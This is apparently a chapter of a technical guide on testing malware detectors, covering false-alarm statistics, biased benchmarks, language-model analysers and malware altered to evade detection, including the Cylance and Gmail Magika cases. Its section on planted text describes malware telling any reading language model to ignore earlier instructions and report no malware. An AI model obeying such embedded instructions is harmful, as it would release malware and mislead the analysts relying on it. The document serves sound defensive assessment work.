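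## Measuring detection and false alarms

A detector from a trustworthy supplier, with no sign of a backdoor, may still miss most malware or raise more false alarms than analysts can handle. The assessor therefore has to measure its detection rate and false-alarm rate at the same threshold, on files like those the network receives.

### What the two rates mean on the network

Suppose the detector flags 95% of malicious files. On the illustrative network, which receives 100 malicious and 9,999,900 benign files a month, it raises 95 correct alerts. The number of false ones depends on the false-alarm rate:

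| False-alarm rate | Correct alerts a month | False alerts a month | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | about 10,000 | 0.9% |
| 0.03%, the most the analysts can handle | 95 | about 3,000 | 3% |
| 0.001% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

The last column comes from this formula, where D is the detection rate, F is the false-alarm rate and m is the share of files that are malicious (here 0.00001):

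share correct = D × m / (D × m + F × (1 − m))

As with the backdoor tests, few alerts are correct when malicious items are rare. Ignoring m when judging alerts is called the base-rate fallacy.

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% can work well where malware is more common. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector tuned to that rate for PyPI, the public store of Python software packages. Over 37 days, it screened 91,949 packages and raised an average of 2.48 correct alerts and 2 false ones a day. More than half of the alerts were correct because at least one package in 1,000 was malicious, about 100 times the share on the illustrative network.

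Even perfect detection is of little use if the false-alarm rate is high. *When Benign Is Unverified* (2026) examines a sign of code injection that appeared in every malicious record of a public memory-forensics collection, but also in 53.4% of the benign ones. If 1% of records were malicious, about one alarm in 54 would be correct. At the illustrative network's share of malicious records, about one in 53,000 would be correct.

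The table keeps detection at 95% to isolate the effect of false alarms, but a real detector finds less malware as its threshold rises. Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, tested S1Mal, which combines a language model with decision trees. S1Mal found 93.47% of malware at a false-alarm rate of 1.45%, but only 59.15% at 0.1%. An assessor can therefore learn very little from a vendor's detection rate without the corresponding false-alarm rate.

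### How many files the test needs

Suppose the network's owner wants a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000, and a test on n benign files produces no false alarms. If the true rate were p, the chance of such a clean result would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The test supports a rate below p at 95% confidence if that chance is 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

For p = 0.00001, n is about 300,000. A test on 10,000 files that produces no false alarms only supports a rate below about 0.03%, which could still mean 3,000 false alarms a month.

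Collecting more files than the minimum is sensible. Even a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 1 in a million would raise at least one false alarm in about a quarter of tests on 300,000 files. After one false alarm, the test would need about 474,000 files to support the same claim. Three false alarms among 300,000 files give a measured rate of 1 in 100,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 2.9 per 100,000. On the network, that is 20 to 290 false alarms a month.

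Measuring detection takes fewer files. If the detector finds 95 of 100 malicious files, the 95% interval is roughly 89% to 98%. With 1,900 of 2,000, the interval narrows to 94–96%. The network receives only 100 malicious files a month, so the assessor has to obtain most of the test malware elsewhere, preferably from incidents at similar organisations.

The benign files should come from the network, where 300,000 is only 3% of a month's files. But a random sample of that size would contain about three malicious files. A good detector would flag them, and an assessor who assumed the whole sample was benign would count them as false alarms. Analysts therefore have to examine every flagged file before anyone calculates the false-alarm rate.

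A public collection of benign software can't replace these files, because the calculation applies only to the kind of software in the sample. In Canale's tests, the share of benign files that MalConv flagged rose from 0.09% to 30% when the development tools were unfamiliar. If 1% of the illustrative network's files came from such tools, they would cause about 30,000 false alarms a month, ten times what the analysts can handle. A test on 300,000 files from familiar tools would not reveal this problem.

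The formula also assumes that the files are independent. If 4,000 of them belong to one in-house program, a single mistake may cause 4,000 false alarms, or the detector may avoid that mistake and look better than it is. The assessor should report how many separate programs the sample contains. A statistician can calculate an interval that accounts for this grouping by repeatedly resampling whole programs and measuring how much the false-alarm rate varies.

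### Running the test in time order

Suppose the supplier trained the detector on files that appeared up to the end of March. The assessor records the hash of that version, so that nobody can swap in another, and uses April's files to set the threshold. For the illustrative network, the assessor chooses the lowest threshold that flags no more than 0.03% of April's benign files. The assessor then runs the detector on files from May to July without changing the threshold.

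Fixing the threshold in advance matters because the false-alarm rate often changes on new files. Basciano and colleagues set theirs to flag 1% of benign files in a validation set, but it flagged 1.45% of those in the test set. On the illustrative network, that difference would add about 45,000 false alarms a month. If they had picked the threshold after seeing the test results, they could have reported exactly 1%, which would have hidden the increase. They did use the test results to pick the threshold for their detection figure at 0.1%, so that figure is probably somewhat too high.

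Alharbi and Syed (2026), in *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage*, go further by specifying their whole protocol, including the hypotheses, before testing. They set the threshold to catch 95% of the validation malware. That suits investigators who work down a ranked list, but setting the threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate works better for a network with a fixed number of analysts.

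A file is usually dated by the day an outside service such as VirusTotal first received it. *EXE-Bench* (2026) tested Windows detectors on files from 2019 to 2022, but only 33% of those programs were on VirusTotal, so it relied on the dates recorded inside the programs. Malware authors can falsify these dates, so an assessor who must use them should check whether the results change when files with doubtful dates are left out.

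The report should give the number of files used to calculate each rate, the interval, and separate results for each month, file type and source of software. It should also count files that the detector could not process, using the label the product would give them in service. If the product lets unreadable files through, each unreadable malicious file counts as a miss.

### How published results become inflated

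Researchers have known about most of these problems for years. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) examined why published detectors for Android malware had F1 scores of up to 0.99 when the problem was plainly unsolved. F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alerts that are correct. The paper identified two causes, temporal bias and spatial bias. Temporal bias arises when the training data contains files newer than some of the test files, so the model learns from information it would not have in real use. Spatial bias arises when the data contains an unrealistic share of malware.

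Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the study in the extended version of *TESSERACT*, using 259,230 Android apps, about 10% of them malicious. They trained well-known detectors on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from 2015 to 2018. Performance was up to 50% lower once they removed the biases. Windows and PDF malware changed less over time in their case studies, so the Android figure is a poor guide to how inflated a Windows detector's results are.

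*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020), by Arp and colleagues, widened the criticism to ten pitfalls, including inaccurate labels, tuning a system with the test data, and testing only in the laboratory. It found that these pitfalls were common across security research.

A random split is the simplest way to introduce temporal bias. If a criminal group releases 50 variants of one program over a year, a random split puts some in training and some in the test, so the model only has to recognise variants of files it was trained on. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) measured the effect for models that identify a file's malware family from an image of its bytes. When the test files were newer than the training files, 2.3% of them had a near-duplicate in training and accuracy was 20.6%. With random splits, 17–18%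 had a near-duplicate and accuracy was 45.4%. According to the study, the gap has two causes, because the time-ordered split leaves fewer near-duplicates and also tests the model on later malware.

Near-duplicate files can make up most of a malware collection. Basciano and colleagues filtered BODMAS, a widely used set of Windows malware from 2019 and 2020, by keeping one file from each group with identical executable sections. This removed 79.8% of the malware and left 11,562 files. Without such filtering, a test on a collection like this mostly measures how well a detector handles a few prolific families.

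EMBER2024, the largest recent public benchmark with both malicious and benign files, avoids several of these faults. It has 3.2 million files, with those from 52 weeks used for training and those from the next 12 for testing. But Joyce and colleagues removed near-duplicates only within each week, so a test file may closely resemble a training file from an earlier week. Twelve families also account for 34% of the malware. The dataset fairly represents the malware an ordinary company receives, but it overstates how well a detector would catch a program written for one target.

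Joyce and colleagues provide a harder test using 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product missed at first. Their model's AUC fell from 0.9969 on the ordinary test files to 0.9542 when these files replaced the ordinary malware. This means the share of malicious-benign pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from about 0.3% to 4.6%. A related measure based on the share of correct alerts fell much further, from 0.997 to 0.572. Part of that fall was due to the lower proportion of malware, which made up half of the ordinary test but only about 2% of the hard one, rather than to the difficulty of the files.

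The share of malware affects F1 just as strongly. A detector with 95% detection and a 1% false-alarm rate has an F1 of 0.97 if half the files are malicious, 0.93 if a tenth are, and 0.002 on the illustrative network. An assessor should therefore ask for the detection and false-alarm rates and ignore F1 and plain accuracy.

Leaving out files with disputed labels also tends to make tests easier. Kan and colleagues counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it and benign if none did, and left out the roughly 9% in between. EMBER2024 also discards uncertain files. These rules are sensible for building a dataset, but they remove the files a detector is most likely to get wrong. Microsoft's *Ire identifies another LOTUSLITE specimen* describes a program that gives an outsider control of a computer. On 28 May 2026, one of 72 products on VirusTotal flagged it, and a week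 later 7 of 70 did. EMBER2024's rule would have discarded the file on the first date and labelled it malicious on the second, provided at least five of the seven products were unrelated.

Waiting does not settle every label. *AndroTruth* (2025) collects Android malware that experts have described in technical reports, including samples of one family, Gigabud, that no engine detected. A rule based on votes would label those samples benign, so a detector that correctly flagged them would be scored as raising false alarms.

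Differences between the malicious and benign collections can inflate results even when dates and labels are correct. Basciano and colleagues found in a pilot that the year in a program's internal timestamp separated malware from benign files with an AUC of 0.83, because the two sets came from different periods. They removed such clues before testing. Canale found a similar clue on Apple computers. The AUC of a model that read file headers fell from 0.999 to 0.54, barely better than guessing, once the malware no longer came in a format that runs on several types of processor.

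Testing on a collection that somebody else assembled can expose these clues. *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection* (2026) reports that models did much worse on the public collection ERMDS when their training data excluded it. Adding ERMDS to the training data made the models worse on another collection, SOREL-20M. More varied training data therefore does not guarantee better results on a particular network.

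### Independent product tests

Few network operators can run a large test on every product they consider, so many start with published tests. Commercial laboratories such as AV-TEST and AV-Comparatives install products on ordinary Windows computers, expose them to a few hundred current attacks, and scan a larger set of recent malware. They also count false alarms on legitimate software and measure how much each product slows the computer. SE Labs runs targeted attacks from start to finish and combines the results with those from tests on legitimate programs.

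These tests cover the complete product, including its signatures and cloud service, so they are closer to real use than a test of the model alone. But by the calculation above, a product that blocks all of 400 attacks could still miss about 0.75% of similar ones, so a score of 400 rather than 398 doesn't show that a product is better. The legitimate software in the tests is mostly popular commercial programs. Assessing a product for a classified network also requires results without the vendor's cloud, which AV-Comparatives publishes for some of its tests.

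Each year MITRE, a non-profit that runs security programmes for the US government among others, picks real attackers, reproduces their methods step by step, and records which steps each EDR product detects. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Pull Out of MITRE Evaluations Test* (2025), the 2024 round covered North Korean hackers and two ransomware groups, and the 2025 round a criminal collective and Chinese-aligned espionage. MITRE's chief technology officer, Charles Clancy, told the magazine that results should not be compared from year to year because each round differs so much.

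The results show whether analysts would see an intruder moving through a network, which a file scan cannot show. A round contains only a few attacks, so the results do not give a detection rate for malware in general. They also do not give a false-alarm rate that anyone could apply to 10 million files. eSecurity Planet noted that the detection part of early rounds ignored false alarms, so vendors could make their products more sensitive than any customer would tolerate. MITRE began recording the volume of alerts in 2024 and says it rebalanced the 2025 round to favour alerts that give analysts useful context.

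MITRE does not rank the products, but vendors advertise their results. Palo Alto Networks (2025) claimed to have detected 100% of techniques in two successive rounds. SecurityWeek quoted a warning that vendors who claim 100% have probably selected favourable results, used unrealistic settings or treated the exercise as a competition. An assessor shown such a claim should ask for the product's settings and alert count in the same test.

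Techzine counted 30 vendors in MITRE's evaluations in 2022, 29 in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025. Microsoft announced in June 2025 that it would not take part that year, and SentinelOne and Palo Alto Networks followed in September. All three said they wanted to put their resources into their products, and SentinelOne (2025) added that it still supported MITRE's work. Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return* also pointed to investment in other areas and to market conditions.

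Clancy accepted that taking part requires a great deal of vendors' staff time. He conceded that MITRE may have made the 2025 test too hard. He also said that a forum where vendors helped set the test's aims had lapsed, and that he intended to revive it for 2026. Igal Gofman of CrowdStrike gave a less flattering explanation, calling the tests "vendor theater" that served publicity more than security. CrowdStrike competes with all three vendors and did take part in 2025.

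Because of the withdrawals, an assessor choosing between, say, Microsoft's product and CrowdStrike's has no common MITRE result for 2025 and has to rely more on tests run on the network itself. The withdrawals are not evidence that the three products are weak.

### How accurate language models are

Vendors increasingly offer language models, the technology behind chatbots, to examine suspicious files. These models are appealing because they can generate an explanation with each verdict. The models' accuracy has varied widely in tests, most of which used small samples.

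General-purpose models do badly when they judge a program from its code alone. *A Decompilation-Driven Framework for Malware Detection with Large Language Models* (2026) tested several models on decompiled code from Windows programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 80.1% accuracy, and detected 74.4% of the malware. Those figures and its precision imply that it also flagged about 15% of benign files. Basciano and colleagues report that a conventional classifier reached 98.5% accuracy, and that Gemini's accuracy fell to 64.2% on files from 2025.

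Models do better with a record of what the program did. Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, gave Gemini 3 Pro sandbox reports on 500 malicious and 500 benign files. The model detected 96.2% of the malware but flagged 8.8% of the benign files, which Saul and colleagues judged too many for practical use. It can raise false alarms over behaviour that benign programs also show. For example, it called a legitimate program malicious partly because the program changed the computer's proxy settings, which 158 of 7,006 benign programs also did.

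Saul and colleagues then had the language model turn its assessments into testable rules. Of 13,998 rules, they kept the 8,648 that worked properly and flagged none of the 7,006 benign files. Their full system, Trident, takes a majority vote between these rules, a conventional decision-tree model and the language model's classification. It detected 96.4% of malware with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%, while the decision-tree model alone detected 93.6% with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%.

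The measured false-alarm rate of 0.03% is just what the illustrative network's analysts can handle, but it is based on only about ten false alarms among roughly 34,000 benign reports from the later months. The true number for the network could be anywhere from about 1,400 to 5,400 false alarms a month. The test malware also dates from 2019 and 2020, years before Gemini 3 Pro existed, so the model's training data may have included published analyses of the same families. That would be a new form of temporal bias.

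Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* (covered by SiliconANGLE, August 2025) describes a system that takes a program apart with the tools human analysts use, records its evidence and judges whether the program is malicious. In a test on Windows drivers, Project Ire flagged 83% of the malicious drivers and 2% of the benign ones. Microsoft did not state how many drivers were in the test.

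Microsoft also tried Project Ire on nearly 4,000 files that its other automated tools could not classify, all created after the language models' training ended. This is the better test because it avoids the temporal bias and uses files that would otherwise have gone to an expert. Project Ire found 26% of the malware and flagged 4% of the benign files, and 89% of the files it flagged were malicious. The 89% is high mainly because about 55% of the files were malicious, a share that can be calculated from the other three figures. Microsoft's *Project Ire* page still gave the driver figures in August 2026. Its June report on the LOTUSLITE program described a correct verdict on a single file, and one result can't establish an error rate.

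Newer designs return a probability instead of a written answer, so an operator can set a threshold. When Basciano and colleagues asked 13 such models directly whether a file was malicious, the AUC ranged from 0.40, worse than guessing, to 0.86. S1Mal reached 0.9946 with decision trees trained on the answers to 32 narrower questions about behaviour and on the language model's internal representation of the file. A conventional model using the same facts about each file reached 0.9901, so most of that accuracy did not require a language model.

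Applied to every file on the illustrative network, these systems would raise the following numbers of false alarms:

| System | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | False alarms a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading code | 74.4% | about 15% | 1.5 million |
| Gemini 3 Pro, reading sandbox reports | 96.2% | 8.8% | 880,000 |
| Project Ire, hard files | 26% | 4% | 400,000 |
| Project Ire, drivers | 83% | 2% | 200,000 |
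| S1Mal | 93.5% | 1.45% | 145,000 |
| Trident | 96.4% | 0.03% | 3,000 |

The test files differ too much to rank the systems from the table. Microsoft built Project Ire for the few files that other tools leave unresolved. A language model makes more sense as a second check on files the main detector has already flagged. If it checked the month's 95 correct and 3,000 false alerts with the error rates of Gemini 3 Pro, it would keep about 91 correct alerts and 264 false ones, raising the share of correct alerts from 3% to 26%.

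That estimate is probably too favourable, because harmless files that one detector wrongly flagged are likely to look suspicious to another. With Project Ire's rates on hard files, the second opinion would keep only 25 of the 95 correct alerts. Operators should therefore use a language model to decide which alerts analysts read first, but should not let it close any until they have measured, on their own network's alerts, how many real ones it would dismiss.

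## Testing against malware altered to evade detection

Most published detection rates are measured on malware whose authors never tested it against the detector. An intelligence service that wants to enter the network of 50,000 workstations can alter its malware, run its own copy of the detector on the result, and repeat until the detector labels the malware benign. The assessor therefore also needs the evasion rate, which is the share of detected malware that a skilled attacker can alter so that it still works but the detector labels it benign.

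### Changes that leave the malware working

Much of the research on deceiving models used images. An attacker can shift the colour of every pixel slightly, and a person will still recognise the picture. A program breaks more easily, because one changed byte in an instruction can make it crash. Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, state the requirement formally. If x is the original program and x′ the altered one, an attack succeeds only when:

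detector(x′) = benign, x′ is in S(x), and behaviour(x′) = behaviour(x)

S(x) is the set of valid programs that the attacker can make from x.

In another respect, an attacker has more freedom with malware than with a picture. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) point out that no person has to find the altered file convincing. An attacker can add megabytes of useless content to a program and leave it just as harmful. Nasr and colleagues found that files in most common binary formats can be arranged so that more than 1,000 of the first 2,048 bytes are free to change. The number of changed bytes therefore measures how fragile a model is, but it puts no real limit on an attacker.

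Many studies alter the list of features that the model takes as input, rather than the malware file itself. This is quick, but the altered list may describe a program that cannot exist. For example, the frequencies of the 256 byte values must add up to 1, and adding content to change one frequency also changes the file's size. Such a study shows how sensitive a model is to changes in its input, but doesn't measure how often real malware would evade it.

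*Learning to Look Benign* (2026) distinguishes altered files that have a valid format but do not run, files that run but no longer do harm, and files that keep their full malicious function. Only the last kind is useful to an attacker, and proving that a file is of that kind takes work. *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction* (2025) reports a 24.9% success rate for attacks that it describes as preserving function. Its evidence is a set of checks on the file's structure, sections, imported functions and randomness, but a program could pass them all and still crash. The paper also seems to discount the success rate twice for files that failed the checks. The attacks succeeded 29.3% of the time and 92.4% of the files passed. Multiplying these gives about 27%, and multiplying by 92.4% again gives roughly the published figure.

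Hoffman reports a view among researchers that laboratory attacks on malware-detection models rarely pose a real threat, because the altered malware stops working or another part of the product catches it. This is a fair criticism of many experiments, but it is weaker when an opponent can test each version in private and discard the ones that fail.

### How much access to assume

Testers define an attack by what the attacker can learn about the detector.

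| Access | What the attacker can do | Where it is realistic |
|---|---|---|
| Full knowledge | Read the model, the feature-extraction code and the settings, and work out which changes lower the score most | Anything the vendor installs on customers' computers |
| Scores only | Submit files and see a number, so each attempt shows whether a change helped | A service that returns a risk score |
| Verdicts only | Submit files and see "malicious" or "benign", so most attempts reveal little | A cloud service or mail gateway |
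| Substitute model | Practise on a similar model and hope the result works on the real one | A detector the attacker cannot obtain or query |

The assessor should assume that a state adversary fully understands every part of the product that an ordinary customer receives. Hoffman cites a 2021 report by the security company Recorded Future that a unit of the Chinese military was buying foreign antivirus products, probably to find ways to evade them. A buyer can also query the vendor's cloud service, although the vendor may record those queries.

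This problem is worse if the illustrative network cannot reach the vendor's cloud. The cloud models are the part of the product that an adversary is least able to copy. Without them, an adversary can buy everything that protects the network except what the operators add themselves, such as their threshold and their list of files that pass unchecked. A private threshold gives limited protection. In their two strongest attack settings, Ponte and colleagues assumed that the attacker had stolen the model without its thresholds. The attacker picked a threshold that flagged 1% of benign files in another collection and aimed for scores below it.

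### Cylance, 2019

The reverse-engineered antivirus engine in Hoffman's account was CylancePROTECT. On 18 July 2019 the Australian company Skylight Cyber announced that it had found a strong bias in the engine towards a particular computer game. Malware looked benign to the model when text strings associated with the game were attached to it. TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that the method worked on all of the top ten malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90% of a larger sample of 384.

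A simple calculation shows how added text can do this. Suppose a model adds up the evidence in a file to get a sum s = 5.3, which converts to a score of 0.995. If the added strings contribute −7, the sum falls to −1.7 and the score to 0.15. All the evidence of malice is still in the file, but the benign evidence now outweighs it. Cylance's model, a neural network, was more complicated but had the same kind of weakness.

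The parties disagreed about how serious the problem was. BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance, denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. CERT/CC's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), a notice from a vulnerability-coordination centre, gave a success rate of about 85% and reported that Cylance's own tests had found 50%. It added that an attacker would need little effort either way. The success rates cover only the verdict on a file, so they don't show how often the product's memory and script controls would have stopped the malware once it ran.

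BlackBerry added tampering checks to the code that extracts features, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Customers began receiving the patch automatically on 21 July, three days after the disclosure. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. CERT/CC expected the patch to block attacks using the published strings and make similar attacks harder, but judged that the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It recommended using other layers of detection as well as the patch.

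CERT/CC was sensible to be cautious, because a test with the old strings would show only that the vendor had blocked them. To learn whether the weakness had been fixed, someone would have had to study the new model as thoroughly as Skylight Cyber had studied the old one.

### Gmail's file router, 2025

Nasr and colleagues, most of them at Google, studied Gmail's malware detector, which is used on a very large scale. It first compares an attachment with known malware, then identifies the file's type and sends the file to a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF documents. One of the tools that identify the type is Magika, a neural network that Google had also released to the public. The researchers attacked Magika rather than the malware scanners, because a scanner built for another type of file is likely to miss a malicious PDF.

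The public Magika model had the same parameters as the one in Gmail, so the attackers had full knowledge of the Gmail model. Magika also reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from the beginning, middle and end. On 1,130 files of 113 types, changing five bytes was enough to fool it 90% of the time, but this test ignored whether the files still worked. The researchers then tested seven common formats, allowing only changes that kept the format valid. Fooling Magika 90% of the time now required changing up to 13 bytes, and with more changes the attack always succeeded.

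Those percentages measure how often the router chose the wrong type. The evidence that malware could get through the whole service is a single malicious PDF, which the researchers sent to a second account of their own with Gmail's permission. They chose a file that popular antivirus scanners had missed. They removed its .pdf extension because Gmail's other rules would otherwise have sent it to the PDF scanner regardless of Magika's output. The experiment proves that a route through the service existed, but not what share of malicious attachments could have used it. The files in this demonstration are the only ones the researchers confirmed to be working malware.

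The team then looked for a defence that would work if Google kept its production model private. Retraining the same design from a different random start cut the success rate of attacks that changed ten bytes to 35%. But attackers recovered most of the loss by training several substitute models and looking for changes that fooled all of them. Secretly changing which parts of the file the model read also failed against an attacker with enough substitutes.

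The defence that worked uses a secret key and one round of the AES encryption standard to scramble a file's bytes before the model processes them. An attacker without the key cannot predict how a changed byte will appear in the model's input. Even with 512 substitute models trained on other keys, the attack had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling takes less than a microsecond per file, and Google has added it to Gmail.

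The fall from 90% to 20% reflects two changes, because the attacker in the second test also lacked access to the exact model. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with full access could still succeed. Google can keep Gmail's key on its own servers, but a vendor of workstation software would deliver the key to every customer, including a hostile one. The vendor could train a separate model with its own key for the defence network, and the operators could run it on a guarded server. An adversary who bought the commercial product would then find that copy less useful for attacking the network, until an intruder stole the network's key.

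### Attacks prepared on another model

If attacks built on one model always worked on another, keeping a model private would not protect it from them. *Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested how well attacks transfer between two very different designs. The target was a set of 200 decision trees that classified Windows files from 30 features with 88.2% accuracy. The substitute, a small neural network trained to copy the target's verdicts, was 74% accurate.

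The researchers calculated changes that would mislead the neural network and tried them on the trees. One method moved every feature once, by a fixed amount, in the direction that raised the network's error. The other took ten smaller steps and recalculated the direction each time. The single-step method had a higher peak success rate, 52.9% against 45.2%. Alevcan and colleagues suggest that repeated steps exploit peculiarities of the neural network that the trees do not share. The repeated steps also produced changes about a fifth smaller on average, which may explain part of the difference.

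The 52.9% is the target's total error rate on altered inputs. It includes benign files wrongly flagged as malware, since about half the test files were benign, and the target already misclassified 11.8% of unaltered files. For malware alone, the detection rate fell from 89.3% to 47.5%, a large drop given that the attacker never looked inside the target.

However, the researchers altered only the features and never built working files from them, which is why they call the result an upper bound. A real attacker might still exceed this bound, because the researchers also limited how far each feature could move, and an attacker can go past that limit by adding as much content as the program can hold.

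Evasion rates against commercial products vary widely. *Adversarial Malware Generation in Linux ELF Binaries via Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) collects figures from earlier work. In one study, altered malware evaded a decision-tree model 53.84% of the time but leading antivirus engines only 2.31% of the time on average. A tool called MERLIN reached 80% against a research model and 70% against a commercial product, and Lucas and colleagues reported up to 85% against commercial products in 2021. The attack tools, malware and products all differed, so averaging these figures would be meaningless. An assessor cannot predict a product's evasion rate from an attack on a research model and has to test the product itself.

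### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Hoffman argues that making a model harder to deceive tends to make it less accurate. A model uses any pattern that helps it predict, including unreliable ones such as text that happens to be common in benign software. Removing those patterns prevents attackers from exploiting them, but it also removes information that helped the model classify ordinary files. A malware detector's developer may therefore have to choose between catching more ordinary malware and catching more malware altered to deceive the model.

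He supports this with two examples from security. Training a detector of malicious network traffic on altered samples improved its detection of altered traffic but made it worse on ordinary traffic. Microsoft built models that count only signs of malice, so adding benign content cannot lower their scores. The models resisted this disguise, but their overall detection rate was significantly lower. Microsoft uses them alongside other models.

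The usual way to harden a model is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model, adds the successful attacks to the training data with the correct label, and trains again. In the notation used earlier, the developer looks for model settings θ that solve:

minimise over θ the average, across training files x, of the largest L(θ, x′) for any x′ in S(x)

L is a penalty for a wrong answer. The developer cannot search all of S(x), so they use an attack tool to approximate the worst case. The model may learn to recognise what that tool produces but remain weak against other tools.

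The Gmail study supports Hoffman. Without adversarial training, the file-type model was 99% accurate on ordinary files. Training against changes of up to 10 bytes lowered this to 97%, and training against 15 bytes brought it below 90%. In each case, attacks that changed more bytes than the training had covered soon succeeded nearly every time. Nasr and colleagues abandoned the approach because even a small loss of accuracy would affect millions of users.

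Jurečková and colleagues found no such drawback. They trained a separate decision-tree model for each of three malware families and attacked each model with a tool that learns which changes to malware evade detection. They then compared one round of adversarial training with several rounds, in which the tool attacked each new version of the model.

| Malware family | Evasion before | After one round | After repeated rounds | Accuracy on unaltered files, before and after repeated rounds |
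|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.8% | 6.3% | 0% | 100%, 100% |
| Strab | 77.4% | 45.3% | 1.9% | 90%, 98% |
| DCRat | 96.0% | 90.0% | 0% | 98%, 100% |

The DCRat result is a good reason to distrust a vendor who has done only a single round, because the attack tool found other changes that worked. Repeated rounds look far better, but the experiment was small, with 250 malicious and 250 benign files per family for training and testing together. The percentages imply about 50 malicious test files in each family. With no evasions in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could still be as high as about 6%. The same tool also produced the attacks for training and testing.

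A test this small also could not reveal the loss of accuracy that matters most to the illustrative network. If hardening raised the false-alarm rate from 0.03% to 0.05%, analysts would receive about 2,000 more false alarms a month, but a test on a few dozen benign files would almost certainly miss the increase. The trade-off is therefore well supported for broad tasks. The counter-example shows that a developer can sometimes avoid it on a narrow task, where a model has to separate a single malware family from benign software.

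Where the trade-off exists, the right choice depends on how much of the malware its authors have altered. Suppose that, at the same false-alarm rate, an ordinary model catches 95% of unaltered and 10% of altered malware, while a hardened one catches 90% and 70%. If a is the altered share, the two catch equal amounts when:

95(1 − a) + 10a = 90(1 − a) + 70a, so a = 5/65 ≈ 0.08

The hardened model catches more if at least eight of the month's 100 malicious files are altered. The break-even point should be lower for a defence network, because a file altered to enter that network would probably do more damage than ordinary criminal malware. A vendor whose customers mostly face criminals has reason to choose the ordinary model. The purchaser should ask which model the vendor chose, and whether a hardened model could run alongside the ordinary one.

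### Text planted for language models

A language model that examines a suspicious program also reads the text inside it, where an attacker can hide instructions to the model. This is a form of indirect prompt injection. Unlike the other changes described here, the hidden instructions need not affect how the program runs, because the computer never has to use that text.

In June 2025 the security company Check Point described a Windows program, which it called Skynet, containing a message that told any language model reading it to ignore its earlier instructions and report that it had found no malware. Check Point tested the program on two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the message and continued the analysis. The malware looked like an unfinished prototype, and whoever wrote it may only have been experimenting.

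Koi Security reported another case in December 2025. A package in npm, the public store of JavaScript software, imitated a well-known programming tool and stole secrets from developers' computers. It contained a sentence saying that the code was legitimate and had been tested. Koi detected the package anyway, and nobody has shown that the sentence misled another scanner. The package's thousands of downloads do not show whether it did, because npm had left the package available after an earlier version was reported as malicious.

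Neither documented case has been shown to work, but two crude attempts are a poor guide to what a well-funded attacker could do with a copy of the language model and time to practise. An assessor can measure the risk by giving the system the same malicious programs with and without planted text, several times each because the answers vary, and counting how many verdicts change. The system's design also limits the damage. In Trident, built by Saul and colleagues, the language model has one of three votes, so the model alone cannot release a file that the fixed rules and the decision trees both classify as malicious. A message addressed to a language model is also unusual in an ordinary program, so a simple signature can send any file containing one to an analyst.

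### A fair test

An evasion test needs testers who are trying to defeat the detector. Hoffman describes a February 2020 study in which researchers defeated 13 published defences, although the inventors had tested each one against repeated attacks. The assessor should keep all altered malware on isolated machines and agree the following rules before the test starts.

1. Fix the model, settings and threshold that the network will use, as in the detection test.
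2. Start with working malware from several families that the detector flags. A file that it already misses says nothing about evasion.
3. Give the attackers the installed product, its documentation and a full explanation of its defences. Run a separate test with less access if the operators plan to keep part of the system private.
4. Fix the budget in staff time, computing and attempts per file, and report success at several points along the way. Ponte and colleagues allowed 500 attempts per file. In the tests by Jurečková and colleagues, the one Strab file that apparently still evaded the hardened model needed 3,118, so a limit of 500 would have produced a perfect score. At the 200 files a second that Canale measured for a static model, 3,118 attempts take 16 seconds.
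5. Try each attack on an unprotected model first. If it fails there too, the attack is faulty and its failure against the product means nothing.
6. Run every altered file and confirm that it does the same harm as the original. Exclude the ones that do not.
7. Include at least one kind of attack that the vendor did not use in training. Make the same sorts of change to benign files as well, to see whether the model has merely learned to flag the changes.
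8. Test the model alone and then the whole product, configured as it will run on the network. Record which stage catches each file, how long that takes and whether an alert reaches an analyst.

Testing both is necessary because the results can differ in either direction. Ponte and colleagues note that an early stage may catch a file that would have fooled the model, for instance when content copied from a benign program happens to match a signature. But an attacker can concentrate on the few files that pass every stage. Their attacks also slowed the system down, so the test should measure the load on the sandbox. They did not attack the sandbox stage because they knew of no stable public tools for it. An assessor who wants that stage tested will need a capable red team.

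An invented example shows how much these rules matter. A vendor alters 200 malicious files with a public tool, finds that its detector still flags 190, and advertises 95% resistance to evasion. An independent team then examines the files and repeats the test.

| Test | Files counted | Files that evade | Evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's test, with 500 attempts per file | 200 | 10 | 5% |
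| The same results without the 150 files that no longer work | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| New attacks on those 50 programs by people who know the defence, with a million attempts per file | 50 | 30 | 60% |
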